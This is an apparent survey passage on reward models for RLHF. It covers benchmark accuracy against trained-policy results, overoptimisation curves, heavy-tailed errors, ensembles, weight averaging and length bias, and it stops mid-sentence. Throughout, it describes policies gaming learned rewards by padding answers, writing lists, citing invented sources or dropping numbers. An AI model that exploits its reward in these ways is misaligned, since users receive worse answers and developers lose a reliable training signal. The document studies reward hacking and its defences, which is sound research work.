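The table groups the 17 reward models. Those of the same lineage started from a Tulu model, as the policy did, and the others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. "Matching prompts" means that a reward model's training data included the collection the PPO prompts came from. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

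| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies differ by only 1.2. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine. Over these nine runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.26, which is no evidence of a relationship in either direction. Adding the three reward models trained on flipped labels raises it to 0.88. Only the correlation without those three is relevant to a developer choosing among decent reward models.

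Best-of-N results follow the benchmark more closely in the same nine models, with a correlation of 0.71. Without the lowest-scoring model, the correlation falls to 0.35.

The plateau may have causes other than the reward models. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report only the best checkpoint from several training configurations. This leaves out any later decline in the policy, so it can hide differences in how well the reward models withstand long training. The DPO model, also trained on the Tulu comparisons, reached about the same level, which suggests the data or the policy itself may set the limit.

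### Why lineage matters

The reward models based on Llama scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-N, yet in PPO they did worse than every other group except the one trained on flipped labels. One raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. This happened even though the lineages are fairly close, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are both fine-tuned from the same base model. The gap remained when the team lowered β to 0.0325. Reward models with a matching lineage but different prompts in their training data also did worse, though by less.

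Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause, but one possibility is that reward models favour responses from their own base model or its relatives. They found a slight preference of this kind when they had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. A reward model based on Llama might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama-like responses instead of better ones. The same reward models were very good at choosing among 16 responses from the Tulu policy before training, so the problem probably arises as training changes the policy's responses.

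The pattern also appears with three other benchmarks, RM-Bench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of the leaderboard's top reward model and apply it to a model related to their own policy, rather than train with the top reward model itself.

### Scoring equally good answers

Most of RewardBench 2 tests only whether a reward model gives the right answer the highest score. The Ties section also tests the gaps between scores, using 102 prompts that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

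Suppose one reward model scores red 3.0, green 2.8 and pink 1.0. It passes because the two correct answers, red and green, differ by only 0.2, while green scores 1.8 higher than pink. A second model scores red 3.0, green 1.2 and pink 1.0. It ranks the answers in the same order but fails, because the difference between red and green is nine times the difference between green and pink. With a KL penalty of β = 1, training on the second model's scores multiplies the odds of red against green by e^1.8, or about 6, but the odds of green against pink by only 1.2, so the policy would learn to say "red" much faster than it learned to stop saying "pink".

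This is the closest RewardBench 2 comes to testing whether a reward model represents the distinctions that matter for a decision. The two models have the same ordinary accuracy. They would also score the same on a test of which colour people prefer, if most people happened to like red. In fact, the second model might predict those people's choices better.

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a good Ties score. One 4-billion-parameter model in the Skywork series averages 75.5 on the benchmark but scores 67.4 on Ties, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the Allen Institute averages 76.1 and scores 88.3. Ties scores correlated less with best-of-N results than scores on most other sections did. This is weak evidence about their value for training, since best-of-N ignores the size of the gaps between scores and the seven tests didn't measure variety among correct answers.

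### Why best-of-N and training give different verdicts

Part of the explanation is that the benchmark and best-of-N are nearly the same task, since both require the reward model to rank the best response in a small set first. A high correlation between them shows that this skill carries over to new prompts, but training a policy requires more than this skill.

Best-of-N also limits the damage a reward model can do. Every response still comes from the starting policy, and with 16 samples the KL divergence from that policy is at most 1.8. Suppose the reward model gives a very high score to a strange kind of response that the policy produces once in 10,000 samples. With best-of-16, a user would see it on about one prompt in 625. PPO would raise the probability of such a response each time it turned up, and it might eventually become the policy's usual answer. An accuracy test would almost certainly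 miss the error, because the test set is unlikely to contain such a response.

Training also depends on the size of score gaps, which ranking accuracy ignores. A training update based on one question can change the policy's answers to others, whereas best-of-N treats each prompt separately, so a reward model's error on a maths question affects only the answer to that question. This could explain why Wen and colleagues found that accuracy in maths predicted maths results under best-of-N but not under PPO.

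### Evidence from 2026

The newest experiments mostly use language models as judges instead of conventional reward models, and accuracy has been a misleading guide to policy quality there too. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with judges of different sizes. Each judge was a Qwen3 language model with a simple classifier on top, which estimated whether a response met each criterion in a science rubric. GPT-4o provided the classifiers' labels and graded the final policies. The table also includes a judge that wrote its verdicts as text. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which averages performance over the criteria that responses met and those they missed. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

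| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B classifier | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B classifier | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B classifier | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B classifier | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The judge with the highest agreement produced the worst policy, and the one with by far the lowest agreement produced the second-best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger classifiers gave many responses scores near the maximum, which left the training algorithm smaller differences to learn from between responses to the same prompt. The evidence covers only one policy family and one kind of rubric. Xie and colleagues also refitted the 1.7B classifier on 500 labelled responses before using it in training, so its agreement score in the table is for a slightly different version.

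*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasoning before choosing the better response. On three benchmarks, their accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Each judge then provided the reward for training an 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

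The judges differed in how often they made the correct choice for unsound reasons. In one example, a judge correctly prefers a reply that comforts someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on that judgment could learn to write lists instead of comforting people. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations and decide whether each judge's reasoning matched them. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

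Across all seven judges used in training, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality, depending on the benchmark. Counting a choice as correct only if the reasoning was also sound raised this to between 0.92 and 0.96. But the low correlations for ordinary accuracy depend heavily on one disastrous judge, RRM-32B. The published scores for the other six judges give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasoning still helps, but ordinary accuracy looks much more useful without RRM-32B. With so few judges, all of these figures are imprecise.

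Larger reward models have produced better policies in some comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, compares reward models of several sizes used to train the same policy. Training with the largest, which had 72 billion parameters, gave the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers. The policy also scored about 3% higher in a maths competition than it did when trained with the 7-billion-parameter model, from which it mostly learned to write longer answers. Scores on the original RewardBench reflected the reward models' quality overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy. It mattered more how easily the policy could exploit the reward model in ways such as writing longer answers.

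The clearest evidence in favour of accuracy comes from robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between how accurately reward models assess robots' actions and how well the resulting policies perform. Accuracy here means low mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct rewards on recorded attempts at a task. Unlike ranking accuracy, this measure reflects how far off each score is. Progress on a physical task is also easier to define than the quality of an essay, so there may be fewer ways to earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted.

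For language models, better tests of reward models can improve predictions of policy performance, but the predictions still aren't reliable. Shang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy usually predicts results better when it accounts for how much each error harms policy gradient, though sometimes still weakly. For rewards that reflect individual users' tastes, the best of three benchmarks in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results.

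### Accuracy as a minimum requirement

Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model. In the experiment with 17 policies, three reward models were trained on flipped labels. The one that scored 41.4 on RewardBench 2 produced a policy about three points below the plateau, the one that scored 22.1 brought no improvement, and the one that scored 6.1 lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

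No single cutoff works everywhere. On RewardBench 2, the plateau started between 41.4 and 49.8 for one policy and one training setup. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, any cutoff that the four classifiers passed would have excluded the judge with written verdicts, even though it trained a better policy than three of them. A cutoff therefore makes most sense for comparing reward models of the same type, on prompts like those the policy will be given.

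Above the minimum, a few extra points of accuracy are a weak reason to prefer one reward model for training. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, whether the reward model shared a lineage with the policy made more difference than the whole range of scores on the plateau. The ranking is more useful for best-of-N, especially when the reward models' scores are far apart. A developer choosing a reward model for training still has to train a policy with each candidate and evaluate the results, as Xie and colleagues did, even though a benchmark is supposed to make that unnecessary.

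## Which errors matter most when the reward is pushed hard?

The most damaging errors are large overestimates of the reward for responses that optimisation can make common, even if the starting policy produces them too rarely to appear in a test set. The same reward model can therefore work well for choosing among four samples but badly for a long training run.

### How overoptimisation happens

Overoptimisation begins when selection favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a policy produces 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest-scoring response is then overrated by 0.75 on average. Best-of-100 sampling returns that response, so it raises the average learned reward by 0.75 without changing the true reward.

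Training repeats the selection on new responses. Each update makes overrated responses, and others like them, more common in the next batch. Eventually the policy produces responses that the starting policy almost never gave. Few or none of these were in the reward model's training data, so it has to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep raising its scores for length past the point where extra length helps. The held-out comparisons came from the old responses, so the average error on them is a poor guide to the error on the new ones.

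Pure noise of this kind only wastes effort. The true reward falls only if the errors are systematic on the responses the policy moves to.

### The curves from 2022

In Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, the true reward followed a simple curve under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in true reward:

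$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants, a and b. Roughly, a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to failures outside the training distribution.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if the gain peaked at N = 20, it would return to zero at about N = 10,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. This curve can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

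Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. The two methods look more alike when compared by learned reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to its starting point, but at any given distance its true reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result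 may depend on their training settings.

One of their findings favours predictive fit. They found weak support for their suspicion that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data.

### What later experiments added

Later work has reproduced the basic pattern with different models and methods, including training on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has moved a KL divergence of K from its starting point, using M comparisons, can gain at most

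$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K in the formula limits how selective the policy can be. The other term limits how much anyone can know, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and every response outside them is average as far as the data can show.

More data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K misses some of the possible gain, and a larger one adds only the risk of overoptimisation.

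They tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller reward models from a different family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data M, they drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached at any N. With the smallest model and error-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80% for √M and 57% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They did not train a policy or use human judgments.

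Their proof also contains an argument for prediction. It uses a reward model that gives each response its expected true reward given all the comparisons, so a response the data gives no information about gets the average score. Any policy's expected learned reward then equals its expected true reward, however much the policy is optimised. Overoptimisation is therefore a failure to predict reward on responses that ordinary tests leave out. A neural network doesn't default to the average score for unfamiliar responses, and may give them very high scores.

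### Why errors at the top dominate

Zhang and colleagues worked out how the effect of an error depends on where it falls in the range of scores. They measure the true reward as a percentile among the starting policy's responses, so it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.5. The reward model replaces each true reward r with a score f(r). The function f may put responses in the wrong order, but its scores must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

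The KL-penalised policy multiplies the starting probability of a response with score u by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). Since the scores began evenly spread, their density w(u) under the trained policy is e^(u/β) divided by its integral from 0 to 1. A response with score u has a true reward of f⁻¹(u). Averaging over the scores gives the policy's expected true reward:

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, f^{-1}(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

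The KL divergence depends only on how the scores are spread, not on the distortion f, so reward models with different errors can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

Suppose one faulty reward model reverses the order of the worst half of responses and scores the rest correctly. A second model does the same to the best half. Each gets a pair wrong only when both responses fall in the reversed half, so both have a ranking accuracy of 75%. The table gives the expected true reward as β falls and optimisation becomes stronger.

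| β | KL divergence | No error | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

At β = 0.02, the average score under the trained policy is 0.98. Without errors, that is also the average true reward. Reversing the worst half changes almost nothing, because the policy produces responses scoring below 0.5 with a probability of about e^(−25). When the best half is reversed, a response with a score u between 0.5 and 1 has a true reward of 1.5 − u, so the average true reward is 1.5 − 0.98 = 0.52. The last column shows overoptimisation, with the true reward rising from 0.5 to about 0.63 and then falling back.

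Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward responses, and that a reward model is good enough for training if it ranks the best responses correctly. In their calculations, ranking just the top 10% correctly brought the policy close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence, even when all the other responses were misranked. They use the theorem to argue for rubrics that separate excellent responses from merely good ones.

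### What the theorem leaves out

Some of the assumptions are mild. Percentiles ignore the size of differences in quality, so if the top half of responses were nearly equal in value, reversing their order would do little harm. Assuming evenly spread scores rules out compressed or inflated ones, but a developer can partly correct those by changing β.

A more serious restriction is that the score depends only on the true reward. Two equally good responses therefore always get the same score, whereas real reward models often score one higher because of a feature unrelated to quality.

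Suppose that one in every 1,000 of the starting policy's responses cites an invented source. These responses have a true reward of 0.2, but the reward model gives them 1.2 because they contain citations. It scores every other response correctly. At β = 0.1, 7% of the trained policy's responses cite an invented source, and its average true reward is 0.85 instead of 0.90. At β = 0.02, 99.9% of them do, and the average is 0.20. The error affects only about 0.2% of response pairs, so it would barely change ranking accuracy.

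This reward model ranks the best responses correctly, which Zhang and colleagues treat as sufficient in their second conclusion. It fails because it gives a bad response a top score too, and the exponential weight in the formula depends on the learned score u, not on the true reward. A reward model must rank the best responses correctly and score everything else below them. Tests that compare only good responses with one another would miss the invented sources, as would a random sample of pairs.

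### Heavy-tailed errors

How much the errors matter also depends on how rare the largest ones are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

They prove that, with a heavy-tailed learned reward, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy, by giving a few responses with enormous errors slightly more often. If errors exceed t with probability 1/t³, the starting policy produces errors above 100 once in a million responses. Raising that to once in 100 adds about 1.5 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the frequency of errors above 1,000 from once in a billion to once in 1,000 also adds about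 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, raising these errors to the same frequencies would add about 1 in each case, at KL divergences of 0.94 and 0.99, so moving further into the tail would not reduce the divergence.

A policy this close to the starting one can't have a much better true reward, provided the true reward is light-tailed. A KL penalty then gives little protection, because the policy that exploits the error incurs almost no penalty. But other policies also score highly under these conditions, and training may not find the useless ones. Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents this problem but may cause others. For example, an agent that trades shares should account for rare, huge losses, and capping its reward would train it not to.

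If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, lowering β raises the true reward without limit, as long as there is always a better output to find.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found no clear sign of heavy tails. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. The highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model and an average score about 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and only one reward model, so it can't rule out heavy tails elsewhere.

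These results imply that light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the falls in true reward that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality, and one of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. True reward follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model scores every response exactly unless the response's true reward is between −1 and 1, where the model adds a random error with mean 0 and variance 4. The model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality and exact for the best responses. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, because these are far more common than exceptional responses. Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward of the selected responses tends to 0 as selection becomes stricter. The calculation instead gives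 a limit of 1, the top of the noisy range, but either way stricter selection never reaches the excellent responses.

### Ensembles

If the dangerous errors are overestimates on unfamiliar responses, a developer could distrust high scores that have little evidence behind them. One way is to train several reward models and check whether they agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With averaging, one badly mistaken model can still raise the combined score. Taking the lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

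The last two methods give up some predictive accuracy. Suppose three reward models score one response 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. The averages are 1.0 and 1.2, so if the average is the best available prediction, people will probably prefer the second response. Using the lowest score favours the first response, by 0.9 to 0.2. A developer who uses the lowest score accepts worse predictions in order to have fewer disasters.

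Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative test in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on human comparisons, giving 25 reward models per size and task. Within each group, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point. But two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time, and their rankings diverged further as training changed the policy. This suggests that reward models with equal loss may not be equally robust.

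Combining five reward models helped, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. In summarisation with best-of-N and the largest size, the selected summaries beat those of the starting policy this often, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, scores averaged | 87.3% |
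| Five with different pretraining, scores averaged | 90% |

Averaging the reward models' scores was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. Most of the benefit therefore came from cancelling out individual errors rather than from pessimism. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average did slightly better only with smaller reward models on summarisation.

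Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and this constant can differ between members of an ensemble. When their scores are combined by taking the lowest, a member may give the lowest score only because its constant is lowest. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty to keep the average score of each pair close to zero.

Ensembles did not help when all the members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the human comparison data, whether the reward came from a single member or the whole ensemble. When the reward was factual consistency, policies learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors, and all the members gave these summaries high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members tend to disagree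 about borderline cases that resemble their training data. On outputs far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement makes the ensemble look confident when it is wrong.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even ensembles with varied pretraining share some failures. It also cites experiments by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, partly because the members came from the same language model.

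### Averaging the weights

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less compute, including ensembles whose members share most of their network and differ only in their final layers. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, then average each parameter across them. This produces one merged model that takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

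Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but it works for reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point. These remain linearly connected, meaning the models on the straight line between them also perform well. Averaging is meant to keep what the fine-tuned models have in common and weaken what only one of them learned, such as a response to mislabelled examples. Ramé and colleagues report that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

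But WARM requires shared pretraining, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining gave ensembles their most useful variety. Averaging can weaken an error that one member made by chance, but not one that all the members learned. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other methods meant to resist exploitation. A bias that the reward models preferred kept growing during PPO training under all three, and fastest under WARM.

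### Scoring by a lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound is the estimated reward minus a multiple of its uncertainty. A policy trained on this bound scores highest when its responses have high estimated reward and low uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the most likely reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data covers the right responses.

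*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes that a reward model should return a whole distribution of possible rewards for each response. One way to turn this into a single score is to imagine an opponent who can make the distribution worse but pays a price τ for each unit of KL divergence. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the opponent's best choice leaves an effective reward of

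$$\mu - \frac{s^2}{2\tau}$$

This is the average minus a multiple of the variance, the same form as the third way of combining an ensemble.

Such a penalty works when the ensemble members disagree more about the responses with invented sources than about other responses. Suppose the ensemble gives the responses with invented sources an average score of 1.2, and the developer subtracts one standard deviation of the members' scores from each average. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for those responses and 0.05 for all others, their score drops to 0.9 while the other scores drop by only 0.05. At β = 0.02, their share of the trained policy's responses falls from 99.9% to 0.4%. If the members agree equally closely on all responses, every score drops by the same amount and the share stays at 99.9%. The penalty also can't distinguish overrated responses from those that deserve their scores, so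 it would equally suppress a rare response that deserved 1.2 if the members disagreed about it as much.

The method is therefore only as good as its measure of uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explores measures that don't need an ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that others have tried switching off random parts of the network or asking a language model how confident it is. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that switching off parts of the network has the same weakness as ensembles, because it doesn't measure how far a response is from the training data.

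Caution during one stage of training can also backfire in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models trained first on a fixed dataset and then on their own responses, with an ensemble of three reward models providing the reward. Holding a policy closer to its starting point in the first stage led to more exploitation of the reward in the second, on responses outside the data the reward models had learned from.

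### Fresh labels

None of these methods can reveal an error that every member shares, but new human judgments of the policy's current responses sometimes can. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model as the policy moves. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, every round gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). Adding up the rounds gives

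$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

At the peak of the original curve, where the gain is b × d, four rounds would multiply the gain by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate, and they expect it to break down when the rounds become very short. The term in a doesn't change, so extra rounds don't recover the part of the learned reward lost to random error. Zhang and colleagues point out that collecting new labels during training is slow and expensive. New labels also can't correct the labellers' own mistakes, such as trusting an invented source.

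## Which features that predict ratings should the model ignore?

A reward model should ignore features that raters wouldn't endorse, even if they predict ratings, because the policy is trained to pursue what the model rewards. Training the model to predict ratings doesn't exclude these features, since the loss doesn't depend on why a feature helps. Raters may not care about a feature that merely accompanies something they do care about, as length and tidy formatting often accompany a complete answer. They may also reward a feature that they would reject on reflection, as many would on learning that they had chosen an answer for its flattery or confident tone. The model should still learn the features that raters value and stand by, such as the correctness of a proof.

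Someone who only wants to predict ratings has no reason to ignore a feature that helps. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models extra inputs, including response length and a measure of toxicity. The models' scores for telling preferred from rejected responses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But when length is an input to the reward, a policy can raise its reward by changing only the length of its responses.

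### A word counter that is right 70% of the time

Suppose raters care only about completeness, and in 100 comparisons the longer answer is also the more complete one in 70. A program that always picks the longer answer would then predict 70% of the judgments correctly, about as many as reward models typically do on human comparisons. In real data, the preferred response was the longer one in 66% of the test comparisons in *ODIN* (2024) and in 58% of those in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025).

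A reward model that can judge content still gains from counting words. Say it identifies the more complete answer 80% of the time from the content, with errors unrelated to length. When content and length disagree, content is the better guide, so adding length doesn't change ranking accuracy. It does cut log loss from 0.50 to 0.45, because the model can be more confident when the two agree and less confident when they don't. The best prediction gives the longer answer a bonus of

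$$\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

although no rater cares about length. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training on that bonus multiplies the odds of a long answer against an equally complete short one by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to pad it. Once the policy does so, the longer answer might be the more complete one in only 50 of 100 new comparisons. Counting words is then no better than chance on new answers, though it still scores 70% on the old ones. The reward model still gives extra reward for length, so the policy begins to overoptimise that reward.

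### How RM-Bench tests substance against style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-BENCH*, a benchmark that separates the two skills. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response in most of the benchmark, so the writer's style doesn't reveal which is correct. For factual questions, the team had GPT-4o insert errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. One altered answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer wrong one 4.66.

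Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which the styles match, easy accuracy on the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy on the three in which the incorrect response does. A model that always preferred the longer response would score close to 100% on the easy pairs and close to zero on the hard ones.

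| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average score among nearly 40 models from 2024 and earlier, yet it did worse than guessing on hard pairs and was right on only 28.4% of hard maths pairs. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests a bias towards plain, short answers.

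Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between scores on RM-Bench and the results of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. This evidence is limited because it comes from only four reward models and the correlation is just short of statistical significance. They also used hard accuracy to predict results in maths and safety but normal accuracy for coding.

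*BiasReducer* (2026) combines RM-Bench's hard pairs with a test based on human votes. The test keeps only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one is at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A reward model that always picked the shorter response would score 100%, so a high score means little unless the model also does well on pairs where people preferred the longer response.

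### Taking length out of the score

One remedy is to train on pairs that differ in a single feature. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. A pair might contain a complete answer and a padded version of it, with the unpadded one marked as better. A model that rewards length would score the padded answer higher, so training on many such pairs reduces the weight given to length.

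ODIN instead gives length an output of its own. The reward model has two outputs, r_Q for quality and r_L for length, and their sum has to predict the human comparisons. Training also minimises

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where L is the number of tokens in the response and ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. This pushes the correlation between length and the quality output towards zero, and the correlation between length and the other output towards one. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on r_Q alone. An earlier method, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), used a separate model to absorb the length bias.

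Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. GPT-4 rated policies trained on ODIN's quality output higher than policies that were trained on an ordinary reward model and gave answers of similar length. Eight college students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the ODIN policies.

But ODIN's quality output still ranked 82% of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer response, and only 45% when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model got 87% and 39%, so most of the gap remained. One possible reason is that the longer responses were more complete in many of these pairs. Another is that ODIN measures the correlation with length across prompts, whereas people compare responses to the same prompt.

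That difference caused problems for *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. It estimates the average reward for responses of similar length and subtracts it from each score. Across 33 reward models, this raised performance on RewardBench by 3.11 points on average. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues retested the method on five reward models with best-of-N sampling. Across all responses to prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the correlation became negative for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. The selected responses improved in some cases and got worse in others, and one reward model lost 3.6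 points of accuracy on maths problems.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove length from the reward model's internal activations instead. They subtract the average activation for concise correct answers from the average for verbose correct answers, which gives a direction p of length 1. They then remove the part of each activation h that lies along it:

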